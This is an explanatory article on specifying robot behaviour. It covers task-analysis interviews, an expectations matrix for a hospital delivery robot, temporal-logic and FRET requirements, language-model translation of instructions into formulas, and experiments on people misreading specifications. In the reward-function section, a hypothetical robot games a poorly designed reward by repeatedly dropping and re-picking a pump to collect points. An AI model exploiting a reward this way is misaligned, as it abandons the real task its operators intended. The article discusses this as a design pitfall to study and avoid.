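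- **Simulation interview.** The expert works through a challenging scenario, which may be no more than a paper exercise with a map, and then picks out the main events and decisions. The interviewer asks how the expert understood the situation at each point and what mistakes a less experienced person might make.

The interviewer then sorts the answers from several experts into a table of difficult elements, reasons for the difficulty, common errors, and useful cues and strategies. If the experts all worked through the same scenario, the interviewer can also see where they disagree and where more than one course of action would be acceptable.

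Suppose a company wants to build a robot that finds and delivers equipment in a hospital, and interviews a porter who does this now. The porter describes four steps: take the request, find the item, bring it to the ward and hand it over. Finding the item is the hardest, because infusion pumps are often not where the records place them. During the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks about a time the porter noticed something a newcomer would have missed. The porter remembers seeing a nurse at the far end of a corridor release the brakes on a patient's bed, and leaving the lift free for it. In the simulation interview, the porter works through a scenario with two urgent requests and a broken lift.

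In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, a retrospective on her work, Militello (2026) stresses that researchers can use each interview on its own and that the interviews are not steps in a sequence. Leahy and Siu, however, present them as three steps and give each a use in robot design.

Militello and colleagues tested the method by having graduate students use it with firefighting commanders and naval electronic warfare technicians as the experts. The students consistently obtained information about skilled judgement and turned it into accurate and important training materials. These results concern training people, and the report left system design to future research. The following year, Militello and Hutton wrote in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)* that the results could also inform interface design. Designing a robot is different because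 its designer cannot assume that it will see, walk and grip things as an interface's human user would.

### What robot task analysis adds

Leahy and Siu therefore extended the task diagram to the physical and sensory parts of a job. Instructions for people mention these only when they go beyond ordinary abilities, as when a job involves heavy lifting or a physiotherapist has to learn to feel for an injury. An engineer interviewing the porter would also ask how heavy the pumps are, how the porter opens ward doors with both hands full, and how the porter tells one model from another. The knowledge audit focuses roboticists on what the expert needs to know, because they may otherwise choose among their favourite algorithms and sensors before they know what information the job requires.

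The simulation interview needs the most adaptation, because as people become skilled, they carry out the lower-level parts of a task automatically and describe them less. The expert user of the text editor vi, who had only to think "delete that word", would probably not have mentioned the keys he pressed. The porter may say "I take it up in the lift" and leave out the habit of backing the trolley in to see who is waiting outside. Leahy and Siu expected that engineers would have to do a good deal of job shadowing, following experts and watching them work. They thought interviews might capture the expectations that an outsider could not list, but that shadowing or demonstrations would probably be needed for those that the expert does not express either.

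Some expectations are common to nearly all jobs, so the engineers can start with a general list. Leahy and Siu looked for these expectations where they first develop, in studies of infants, and where they break down, in studies of neurodivergent people. They also drew on law, linguistics and research on movement. Their list has 15 entries, which include the following:

- People give as much information as the situation needs, and no more.
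- They move efficiently towards their goals.
- Moving faster than usual implies urgency.
- They look at the object they are dealing with or about to deal with.
- Whatever is not forbidden is allowed.

Most entries come with limits. For example, the last one may not hold outside Western legal traditions, and the one about information may not hold for some neurodivergent people.

These are expectations people have of other people, and they may not extend to robots. Leahy and Siu cited research on infants, who attribute intentions to anything that solves problems flexibly, responds to social cues and adjusts its behaviour as conditions change. Autonomous systems increasingly do these things. But a nurse may expect less of a wheeled cabinet than of a robot with a face. *Expecting the expected* (Berzuk, Simon and Young, 2025) gives designers a framework for analysing how and why people form expectations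 of a particular robot. This could help a team decide which of the 15 entries apply to its machine.

### How the matrix works

The expectations matrix lists human expectations along one side and parts of the robot's design along the other. For each cell, the engineers and future users ask whether the expectation affects that part of the design. Leahy and Siu filled in part of a matrix for a self-driving car, with three expectations and three parts of the design: the motion planner, which works out the car's path; the task planner, which decides what to do next; and communication with people outside the car. Four of the nine cells had entries.

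People expect smooth motion, so one entry in the matrix makes low jerk an objective of the motion planner. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a passenger feels it as a jolt. A planner can measure a movement by adding up the square of the jerk over its duration. Suppose a car brakes until it is slowing by 2 metres per second every second. If the braking builds up evenly over 0.2 seconds, the jerk is 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 metres per second cubed, and the total is 10² × 0.2 = 20. If it builds up evenly over a full second, the jerk is 2 and the total is 2² × 1 = 4.

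Smooth motion depends on the motion planner as well as the controller, the software that drives the motors. A common type of planner builds a path from randomly chosen points, and the path is jagged unless somebody adds a correction. An engineer might have missed this problem by assuming that smoothness depended only on the controller, but Leahy and Siu argued that the matrix would reveal it before users complained.

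Two other entries come from the expectation that people look at what they are about to deal with. A pedestrian at a crossing checks whether the driver has seen them, but a self-driving car can't make eye contact. The communication entry is therefore a suggestion that the car signal its attention to acknowledge the pedestrian, and the task planner entry is that the car must determine when to do so. The remaining entry is based on the fact that people reason about what others are thinking. A car's movements will influence what nearby pedestrians do, which could help settle who goes first at a junction.

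Leahy and Siu presented the example as evidence that a systematic procedure can identify issues that engineers otherwise find through repeated testing. They did not claim to have discovered the issues in the example, all of which carmakers were already working on.

The next matrix is an invented example for the hospital robot and does not come from their paper. Its first three expectations come from their general list, and the last comes from the interview with the porter.

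| Expectation | Motion planner | Task planner | Communication with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents move efficiently towards their goals | | Search the likeliest room next, even if the robot has to double back | Explain this to staff in advance |
| Moving faster than usual implies urgency | Keep to one moderate speed on routine trips | Allow a higher speed only for urgent requests | |
| Agents look at what they will deal with next | | | Point a light at the door or person the robot is about to approach |
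| Patients' beds go first | Stop well short of a moving bed | Give up the lift if a bed is waiting | Show that the robot is waiting and has not broken down |

### Change the design or warn the user

When a proposed design conflicts with an expectation, the team can change the design or keep it and warn the user. The hospital team would surely change a task planner that only minimised delivery time, because it would send the robot into the first available lift, even ahead of a patient's bed. The engineers could add a requirement that the robot shall not enter a lift while a patient's bed is waiting for it, and a tester could check this with a bed and a stopwatch. The robot would then need a way to tell a waiting bed from an empty one parked against the wall.

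The search for missing equipment is a better case for a warning. Leahy and Siu used the example of a robot performing a Bayesian search, which assigns each place a probability of containing the object and revises the probabilities whenever the robot looks and finds nothing. Suppose a pump has a 50% chance of being in room A, 30% in room B and 20% in room C, and the robot detects a pump 80% of the time when it searches the right room. It searches A and finds nothing. The chance that the pump was there and the robot missed it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the chance that it is in B or C is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The revised probability for A is therefore 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%, while B rises to 50% and C to 33%.

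The robot then searches B and C. If it finds nothing in either, each room's probability has shrunk by the same factor, so the revised figures are again 50%, 30% and 20%, and the robot returns to room A. A nurse who has already seen it search that room may conclude that it is lost. The engineers could forbid it to search a room twice, but then it would never find a pump it had overlooked. They may prefer to allow repeat searches and tell the staff that the robot sometimes goes back because it can miss things.

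Leahy and Siu wanted users to get the reason along with the warning, and thought users would then be less likely to reject the robot than if they simply had to get used to it. Knowing the reason also helps staff tell a real fault, such as circling a single bed, from intended behaviour, such as returning to a room after searching the others.

Still, a warning is usually the weaker remedy. It narrows the gulf by having the user adapt to the system, and it has to reach every user. A temporary nurse on a night shift may never have attended the briefing. A design team under pressure could also fill the matrix with warnings because they cost less than design changes. Leahy and Siu give no rule for choosing between warnings and design changes, beyond saying that some violations are worth keeping when the robot's performance matters enough.

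### Requirements for what the operator sees

Most of the hospital matrix concerns what the robot should do, and only its last column relates to whether staff can tell what it is doing. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), published by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, puts more emphasis on whether people can tell what the system is doing. It adapts the knowledge audit to find out what people need from an automated partner, and groups these needs under ten themes. Observability covers what the system is doing, how it arrives at its results and how far it has got. Predictability covers what it will do next and how the situation is likely to develop. Both narrow the gulf of evaluation, and predictability can do so early enough for the operator to intervene.

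The interviews take about 90 minutes. The interviewer begins by describing the planned system, because the experts know only the present one and have to imagine working with its replacement. Later questions include what information they would want from the automation while it works, and when they have been confused about what a system was doing. The guide recommends at least three to five experts in each role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would require at least nine interviews.

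The analysts then label each useful statement with its themes and turn the statements into requirements. They can start with a general requirement, such as that the operator be able to redirect the automation's tasks, and make it specific to the system. For an autonomous telescope, this means that the operator can change the scan pattern and can redirect the telescope if it starts to close its dome. The analysts can also start with quotations from the interviews. When Army planners wanted to "see the assumptions" behind a calculation, the analysts wrote a requirement for access to the assumptions and inputs in automated analyses.

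The guide's general requirements for observability include providing information about the system's goals, status, progress and difficulties. The autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006 gave its crew no message about its difficulties. For the hospital robot, an engineer might narrow the requirement to two behaviors that a tester could check: showing the next destination and, within five seconds of any stop, showing the reason for stopping.

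The general requirements for predictability are harder to use. One is that the system behave as the operator expects "under all circumstances". No set of tests could establish this, and an engineer would first need to know what the operator expects, which an expectations matrix could partly show. McDermott and colleagues acknowledged that their requirements are deliberately general, may contradict one another and need adapting to each system.

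They also turned the ten themes into questions for evaluating an existing design, and tried them in 2017 on a military prototype for directing several unmanned vehicles. The prototype showed users a progress bar with a description of what the software was working on. But the software sometimes started a manoeuvre by itself, and users then had to investigate why it had appeared on their list. The trial suggests that the questions can help evaluators find gaps in a design, but it did not compare systems built with and without the guide.

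In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, including the guide, and sorted them into 21 categories. They started from a NASA standard instead of the guide because the standard's requirements were more specific. They could then classify 412 (92%) of another 448 requirements using these categories. A hospital team could use the categories to check whether it had forgotten a whole topic, such as what happens after a failure, but not to learn that beds go first.

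### How developers specify autonomous systems in practice

Such methods are useful only if developers give autonomous behaviour special attention when they write requirements. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that covered whether developers do this, among other questions. The developers responded between April and June 2019, so the data are about six years older than the paper.

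The respondents described how they had specified 51 autonomous components, such as vision-based navigation. For 31 of these, or 61%, they wrote the requirements the same way as for components without autonomy. (The paper's summary gives 53%, which matches 31 out of all 58 autonomous components in the survey.) They used natural language more than twice as often as any formal notation. The requirements were as detailed as those for ordinary components in 63% of cases, and more detailed in a quarter.

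These figures suggest that most teams had no special procedure for making unstated expectations explicit. They do not show that the requirements were poor, since an ordinary specification may be adequate for a simple component. In 2019, the reader of a vague sentence was usually an engineer who could ask what it meant, but now the reader may be an AI coding agent.

Developers reported that human-computer interaction caused moderate or major difficulty for only 9% of components, compared with 67% for the complexity of the system and 57% for an uncertain environment. But developers may have moved on by the time an operator finds a machine's behaviour baffling. Only 38 people gave details of autonomous components. The survey recruited respondents largely through professional contacts and mailing lists, and 40% of all respondents worked in the space industry. Just 12% of the components used machine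 learning, so the results provide little evidence about the systems that developers build today. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey.

### Is there evidence that it works?

Leahy and Siu believed that robot task analysis would reduce the number of design cycles, but they offered a theoretical argument and left validation to future work. Nobody appears to have published a test of the method since. Researchers could give several teams the same brief, have half of them use the method, and count how often each team redesigned its robot before users accepted it. They should also compare the time each team spent, including time on the analysis, because the analysis can be large. Leahy and Siu's 15 general expectations and six example parts of a robot's design would produce 90 cells before a team added any expectations from its own interviews.

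The list also may not catch the most important omissions. The household robot that woke the baby met every requirement its developers had written, and none of the 15 expectations is about noise. The closest is that agents respond to social cues. Somebody filling in that row might think of a sleeping child, but only if they already had the kind of insight the matrix is meant to prompt. An engineer who spent an evening shadowing a parent would be more likely to notice the problem. The interviews and shadowing may therefore contribute more than the matrix, which mainly ensures that the team considers each finding for every part of the robot.

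Shadowing is also limited because engineers can only watch the job as people do it now. The porter has never shared a corridor with a robot, so cannot say what would be annoying about it. Militello and her colleagues have since combined task analysis with other methods to design teams of people and autonomous machines. They call this integrated cognitive analysis, and Militello reports its successful use in military and space operations.

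*Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (2025) pairs role-play with a method that breaks a job into nested subtasks. *Robotic capabilities framework* (2025) describes how designers and robotics engineers tried to agree on a vocabulary for what robots can do, in which each capability would combine a verb and an object. They disagreed even about the word "capabilities". If specialists on the same project can disagree over a basic term, a porter and an engineer may well leave an interview with different ideas of what they have agreed.

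A team can identify the right requirement but lose part of its meaning when writing it down. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes how researchers turned a list of hazards for a robot that helps people dress into formal requirements. One original requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while giving spoken or other audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. A robot that listened but kept talking would satisfy the first and violate the second, yet their formal versions were identical. An engineer who received only the formal versions could not have told the two requirements apart.

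## Writing a robot's task in temporal logic

Researchers formalised the dressing robot's requirements in temporal logic. The best-known version is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Roboticists now also use it to specify robots' tasks, because a planner can take a formula and compute actions guaranteed to satisfy it, at least in a model of the robot and its surroundings. But the formula has to mean what the operator wants, and even researchers who know LTL often write formulas that don't.

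### The four operators

An LTL formula combines simple statements that are true or false at each moment. For the hospital robot, let *pickup* be true when the robot takes a pump from the store, and *deliver* when it opens its drawer for the nurse. A trace is a sequence of moments, each listed with the statements that are true then. Four operators relate these moments to one another.

| Formula | Name | Meaning |
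|---|---|---|
| G x | Always | x holds now and at every later moment |
| F x | Eventually | x holds now or at some later moment |
| X x | Next | x holds at the next moment |
| x U y | Until | y holds now or at some later moment, and x holds at every moment before that |

A statement with no operator applies only to the first moment of the trace. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists several combinations of operators that are useful for robots. G F x means that x happens again and again, as on a patrol. G (x → F y), where the arrow stands for "if … then", means that y happens with or after every x, as when a robot must answer each request.

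### From a formula to a plan

A planner needs a map as well as a formula. The map lists the robot's possible states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and the statements that are true in each state. In the standard method that Tumova and colleagues describe, the planner first turns the formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages that records how much of the task a trace has completed. It then combines the automaton with the map, so that each combined state pairs a state from the map with a stage from the automaton. Ten states and three stages give at most 30 combined states.

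The planner searches these for a path leading to a loop that passes through an accepting stage. The path must end in a loop because LTL describes traces that never end, but a robot that has made its delivery can meet this requirement by waiting where it is. The planner then reads the robot's actions off the path. If there is no such path, no plan on that map can satisfy the formula.

The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, although it is usually much smaller in practice. The guarantee also covers only the map, so the plan can still fail if a door that the map shows as open is locked. The planner also cannot check whether the formula expresses what the operator meant.

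### Pick up, then deliver

Suppose the operator wants the robot to pick up a pump and then deliver it. Here are two ways to write this:

- Strict: F deliver AND (NOT deliver U pickup)
- Loose: F (pickup AND F deliver)

The right half of the strict formula requires a pickup at some moment and no delivery before it. That half can be satisfied without any delivery, so the left half requires one. The loose formula is shorter and follows the English more closely. It requires a pickup at some moment and a delivery at that moment or later.

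In the trace deliver, pickup, deliver, the robot offers the nurse an empty drawer, fetches the pump and comes back. This trace violates the strict formula because a delivery comes before the only pickup. It satisfies the loose formula because a pickup at the second moment is followed by a delivery at the third, and the formula puts no condition on the first moment. Every trace that satisfies the strict formula also satisfies the loose one, but the reverse is not true.

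The planner's automata for the two formulas differ in one transition. Each automaton has three stages: waiting for the pickup, waiting for the delivery, and finished. If a delivery occurs during the first stage, the strict automaton moves to a dead end, while the loose one stays where it is. A planner using the loose formula therefore allows a delivery with an empty drawer.

The loose formula can be correct. If *deliver* only meant that the robot was on the ward, the operator probably wouldn't mind if it passed through the ward on its way to the store. The right formula depends on what the operator wants, which the English phrase "pick up, then deliver" does not fully specify.

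### How often people write the wrong formula

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) reported what they believed was the first in-depth study of how people misunderstand LTL. The study began when two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They ran four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on a university logic course wrote and answered one another's questions, which can bring out difficulties that experts no longer notice. The researchers made the most revealing questions into a survey and gave it to 57 students on the next year's course. They then gave a shorter version to 29 researchers, most of whom worked at least partly in formal methods, the mathematical study of whether systems behave correctly. Finally, they interviewed 11 students who explained their reasoning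 aloud as they answered.

The later rounds had three types of question. The table gives the share of wrong answers, but the top row counts only answers the researchers linked to a specific misconception.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 interviewed students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
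| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas, which is what an operator has to do, produced the most errors in every group. The most common error was leaving out the "always" operator, G. Suppose the hospital robot must keep out of the lift whenever a patient's bed is waiting. Without a G in front, the formula bed waiting → NOT enter lift covers only the first moment, so the robot may enter the lift while a later bed is waiting.

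Students also misread "until". In LTL, x U y requires y to happen eventually, but about half of the 57 students and most of the interviewed students read some formulas as if it didn't. An operator who makes this mistake might write NOT enter ward U permission to keep a robot out until a nurse lets it in. The formula also requires the nurse to give permission at some point, which a planner cannot make her do. Other people put the right condition at the wrong moment, for example by writing "x and y" for "x and then y", which needs the X (next) operator.

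Some people made a mistake similar to the loose formula when asked for a formula requiring a red light to be on at exactly one moment. They wrote F (red AND X G NOT red), which requires a moment when the light is on and after which it stays off, but the light may already have gone on and off several times. They had treated F as if it picked out the first moment when the light was on. Four of the researchers' answers and those of 15 students had this problem, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper. The loose formula is tempting for much the same reason, because a reader thinking about the pickup that F refers to can easily forget what may have come before it.

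Even specialists can make mistakes in these formulas. In an introduction, Tumova and colleagues give a formula for an office robot that includes NOT G epoxy, which is supposed to keep the robot off an epoxy floor. But this only requires the robot to be off that floor at some moment. The formula needs G NOT epoxy to keep the robot off the floor at all times.

Some of the students' errors came from the notation. The 57 students used a version of LTL that called X "after", and some put the word between two clauses, as in English. The software accepted these formulas because it interpreted the spaces between terms as "and". The researchers changed the operator's name for the interviews, and the board responsible for the modelling language Alloy agreed to stop treating ordinary spaces as "and". Such changes reduce the articulatory distance, but they will not help someone who leaves out an "always",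 because that mistake is about meaning.

All the students took the same course at one university, and the 29 researchers wrote only two formulas each. Most questions were about a panel of coloured lights, and participants had no software to test their answers. Such software might have caught some of the errors, but not one that the user had made in both the formula and the system under test.

### Reward functions

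Many robots learn instead from a reward function, which scores each situation or action. A learning algorithm then looks for the behaviour with the highest total score. Experts get these scores wrong too, although scores may seem easier to write than formulas. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) observed experts in this kind of learning as they wrote reward functions for a simulated creature that had to keep itself fed and could eat only when it was not thirsty. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it seemed in itself, but the algorithm maximises the total over time, so some of their functions favoured the wrong behaviour. Some also suited only the algorithm the expert had used for testing.

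The same thing could happen with the hospital robot. Suppose a designer gives it 3 points for a pickup and 10 for a delivery, because delivery matters more. A full trip takes 10 steps and earns 13 points, so 100 steps earn 130. If the robot can put the pump down and pick it up again every two steps, it can earn 150 in the same 100 steps. An LTL formula doesn't add up points, so it avoids this problem. But the two experiments used different people and tasks, and they don't show which language is easier to write correctly.

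### Restricted English: NASA's FRET

People can also write in a restricted form of English and have software produce the formula. FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is a free program from NASA's Ames Research Center that does this. *Plenty to FRET About* used it for the dressing robot. One requirement was that the robot "perform corrective action in a timely manner when corrective action is required". In FRET's restricted English, this became "Upon corrective action required, Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy corrective action applied".

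| Field | Entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Empty | The requirement applies in every mode of operation |
| Condition | Upon corrective action required | What triggers the response |
| Component | Robot | What has to respond |
| Shall | shall | This is a requirement |
| Probability | Empty | The robot must always meet it |
| Timing | within 30 seconds | The deadline |
| Response | satisfy corrective action applied | What must become true |

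Let *c* stand for "corrective action is required" and *a* for "corrective action has been applied", and let F≤30 mean "within 30 steps". FRET then generates:

G ((NOT c AND X c) → X F≤30 a) AND (c → F≤30 a)

The first part requires *a* within 30 steps of each change in *c* from false to true. The second part covers the case where *c* is true from the start. Few engineers would want to write this by hand, and those who did could easily forget the second part.

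The engineer still has to make the choices that determine the formula. According to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), "upon" triggers the response when a condition becomes true, while "whenever" triggers it at every moment the condition holds. If the need for correction lasts five minutes, a single correction in the first 30 seconds satisfies the "upon" version, but the "whenever" version requires one within 30 seconds of every moment in those five minutes. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) explains that FRET builds the formula from the kinds of scope, condition and timing the engineer selects, so changing one ordinary word can change the logic.

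Using the word "before" involves a similar choice. The dressing team required the robot to satisfy "correct dressing performed" before "dressing complete". FRET's formula forbids completion up to and including the moment when correct dressing is first true, so the two cannot happen together. Both the strict and the loose formula for the hospital robot allow a pickup and a delivery at the same moment. The engineers would rule that out if they wrote that the robot shall before *deliver* satisfy *pickup*, but they would need another requirement to make the robot deliver anything. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes FRET's simulator, written explanations and diagrams for checking such details.

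FRET cannot supply facts that the original sentence left out. The 30 seconds came from a specialist's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory, and elsewhere the team translated "timely" as five steps of the model's clock. Formalising 146 requirements took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with that specialist. FRET also lacks first-order logic, which can refer to objects in general. The hospital engineers would therefore need a separate requirement for each pump to make sure that the robot delivers the one it picked up.

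The software did find a conflict that people might have missed. One requirement was that the robot confirm an ambiguous command immediately. Another was that it use more than one kind of input before confirming an incomplete spoken command. No robot could do both when a spoken command was ambiguous and incomplete. The team proposed a new wording but did not report whether it removed the conflict.

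### Translation by language models

Someone using FRET still has to learn its restricted English, but language models accept ordinary sentences, and the best ones now translate most short instructions correctly. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) compared translators on three sets of sentences. The first has 678 instructions to a robot that visits places, carries objects and takes photographs. The second has 1,992 sentences about colours whose formulas contain nested operators. The third has 599 commands for a rover that inspects a mine.

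| Translator | Robot instructions | Nested formulas | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Small question-based translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model, trained for the task | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

The two large models run in data centres, while the others can run on the robot. For the robot instructions and the rover, the question-based translator answers fixed questions, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter, instead of writing a formula symbol by symbol. A program then assembles the formula from the answers, so it is always well-formed, though not always correct.

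A translation counts as correct in these figures if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula in the test data. For "visit street 5, then house 4", the reference formula is F (street 5 AND F house 4), the loose form, which allows the robot to pass house 4 first. The rover's deliveries, in which it takes a sample and then unloads it at the exit, have the same form. A translator that produced the strict formula would get no credit, even if the person giving the command wanted it. The scores therefore partly measure how well a translator matches the conventions of the test data. Schön and colleagues also set out to translate without asking the user for clarification, so their translators have to resolve every ambiguity themselves.

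Errors can also be concentrated in a few requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), six language models each translated 15 requirements five times. About 75% of the attempts were correct, but the rate ranged from 17% to 100% depending on the requirement. For 12 of the 15, every model produced at least one correct formula in its five attempts. Repeated attempts help only if the user can tell which formula is correct, and people use a translator largely because they do not know LTL.

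### Learning from demonstrations

An operator could also show the robot what to do and let software find a formula that fits, but many formulas fit the same demonstration. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a statement *p* that is true at three moments in a row. The operator may have meant that *p* is always true, that it is eventually true, or that it is true for exactly those three moments. Similarly, a demonstration in which the robot picks up a pump and delivers it satisfies both the strict and the loose formula.

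More good examples may not help. Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that the smallest formula that fits any set of good examples is "true", which allows everything. Learning programs therefore usually need bad examples too, or a rule that favours more restrictive formulas. But bad examples can be hard or dangerous to collect for machines such as autonomous vehicles.

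Gupta and colleagues added an explanation in the user's own words. A language model proposes formulas from the explanation and the demonstrations, and a solver repairs them to fit the demonstrations better. In 12 of 17 case studies, this produced better formulas than the language model, ChatGPT 4.0, did alone. However, a formula that fits the demonstrations better can still mistranslate the explanation. In their opening example, a user of an app stays logged in *until* they log out or their session expires. The language model began the formula with "eventually" instead of "always". The repair corrected this but removed the "until".

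### Asking about the traces that matter

An operator who would never demonstrate an empty-drawer delivery can still say whether it would be acceptable. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use such answers to find the formula. Their learner lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far. It takes one as its guess, picks a rival from the list, and searches for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. The user says whether that trace is acceptable, and the learner removes every formula that disagrees with the answer, including either the guess or the rival. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking the user. Programmers can use tests in a similar way to clarify a request for code.

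Suppose four formulas remain for the hospital robot: the strict formula, the loose formula, and a version of each that requires the delivery to come at a later moment than the pickup. The table shows which of two traces each formula accepts.

| Formula | Deliver, pickup, deliver | Pickup and deliver at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| F deliver AND (NOT deliver U pickup) | Rejects | Accepts |
| F (pickup AND F deliver) | Accepts | Accepts |
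| F deliver AND (NOT deliver U (pickup AND NOT deliver)) | Rejects | Rejects |
| F (pickup AND X F deliver) | Accepts | Rejects |

Two questions are enough to choose among the formulas. If the operator rejects both traces, only the third formula is left. Without seeing any logic, the operator has then settled the order of events and whether they may occur at the same moment. The same-moment question is needed because a robot that records its state only once a minute could put both events of a short trip in the same record, even though it cannot be in the store and on the ward at once. The operator may want to accept such a trip.

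Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas. Twenty allowed any sequence of events, and 16 belonged to small simulated worlds, such as an office or a taxi service, where only some sequences are possible. The learner found a correct formula in all 180 runs. Each run began with ten labelled traces, after which the learner needed an average of 6.2 more answers for the unrestricted targets and 2.5 for the simulated worlds, even though there were sometimes millions of candidate formulas.

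The search has to be thorough, because the learner often stopped too early when it compared its guess with only three rival formulas at a time. In the simulated worlds, this left 135 runs with a wrong formula. Testing with 300 random traces exposed the error in only 21 of those runs, because random behaviour rarely reaches the cases where two similar formulas differ.

The "teacher" was a program that knew the target formula and never made a mistake, and no real users took part. The researchers leave a study with people, and with unreliable answers, to future work. People will sometimes misjudge a trace, and the method cannot yet recover from this, because one wrong answer permanently removes the correct formula from the list. Researchers have separately used a game of capture the flag to study how well people judge behaviour against a finished specification.

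The learner could also ask the user for hints in ordinary language, such as whether events happened in the wrong order. Using correct hints to narrow the list of candidate formulas reduced the number of answers it needed by up to 16%, but with incorrect hints it found the right formula in only 54% to 74% of runs. Using hints only to decide which candidates to compare first was safe but saved few answers.

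The target formulas were also small, with at most seven parts by the researchers' way of counting. By the same count, the strict formula has six parts and the third formula in the table has eight. In a trial run, allowing for formulas of up to nine parts took more than a minute and about 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

The learner can query the operator only about statements that someone has already put in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains only *pickup* and *deliver*, its queries can reveal any requirement the operator has about the order of the two, but not how much noise the robot may make.

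## Reading a robot's specification: the capture-the-flag experiments

Once a person or a program has written a formula, the operator has to decide whether it describes the behaviour they want. Many researchers assume that people can do this by reading it. They call specifications in temporal logic "interpretable" or "transparent", usually because every symbol has a definite meaning and the formula is fairly short, whereas a neural network has a huge number of individually meaningless parameters. If they are right, an operator could read a robot's specification and know what the robot would and would not do, which would narrow the gulf of evaluation before the robot moved.

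Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this claim in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They began by searching a database of scientific literature for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" and "explainable". They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social-science research to support the claim, but none used that research to design its method. None of the 25 had asked anyone except its own authors to interpret a specification.

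A single search may have missed some tests, and the researchers knew of several older studies of people reading formal specifications. But the participants in those studies all had some training in formal methods, which most robot users lack.

### Judging every path at once

Siu and colleagues used a simplified game of capture the flag, and Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) later used a similar one in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. In both titles, "STL" stands for signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the operators of linear temporal logic. For example, an STL formula can require a robot's speed to stay below 2 metres per second from the tenth second to the twentieth.

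In the 2024 game, a blue agent on a grid wins if it reaches its objective within 30 steps without coming within one square of any of the red opponents, which do not move. Participants saw a map and a rule that limited where the agent could go and when. They had to judge whether the agent would win on every path that satisfied the rule.

Here is an invented example. The agent starts at the left end of the bottom row of a nine-by-nine grid, in column 1. The flag is at the other end, in column 9, and an opponent stands between them in column 5. At each step, the agent can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. To keep clear of the opponent, it must avoid columns 4 to 6 in the bottom two rows. With X for the column and Y for the row, this rule is valid:

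EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 30 (X = 9 AND Y = 1) AND ALWAYS from time 0 to time 30 (X < 4 OR X > 6 OR Y > 2)

The first half of the rule requires the agent to reach the flag in time, and the second half requires it to stay away from the opponent. If the second half covered only time 0 to time 10, the agent could wait in its corner for ten steps and then walk straight along the bottom row. It would satisfy the rule but lose the game, because it would come within one square of the opponent at step 13.

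The most obvious path goes up two rows, across and back down, and takes 12 steps. It wins and satisfies both versions of the rule, so a person who tries only this path will think both are valid. Finding more winning paths would not prove a rule valid, but one losing path that satisfies the rule is enough to prove it invalid.

This task is harder than deciding whether a single trace satisfies a formula, which Greenman and colleagues' participants usually got right. Siu and colleagues thought this task was also closer to an operator's job, because an operator is more likely to check a set of rules than to compare many traces with them.

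### The 2023 experiment

In the 2023 version of the game, the blue team also had to bring the flag home, and some maps had no opponents. The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers from formal methods groups. Participants earned money for each correct answer, and the highest scorer earned a $25 bonus. After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence in each answer.

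There were three possible answers: the rule was valid, it was invalid because it allowed a loss, or it was invalid because no path could satisfy it. In the invented example, no path could satisfy a rule that required the agent to reach the flag by time 5, because the flag is eight steps away.

The average participant got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone choosing at random would get about 33%, but someone who answered "valid" every time would get about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

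Participants did lean towards that answer, a tendency that Siu and colleagues called affirmation bias. Most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed a loss. The researchers suggested that participants might have stopped looking once they found one winning path. This error is dangerous when checking a robot, because it leads people to approve specifications that allow the robot to fail.

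On average, participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were highly confident in both cases, with no significant difference. Greater familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28), and the familiar group's scores varied widely. A team that asked an expert to approve a specification would therefore learn little from how sure the expert sounded.

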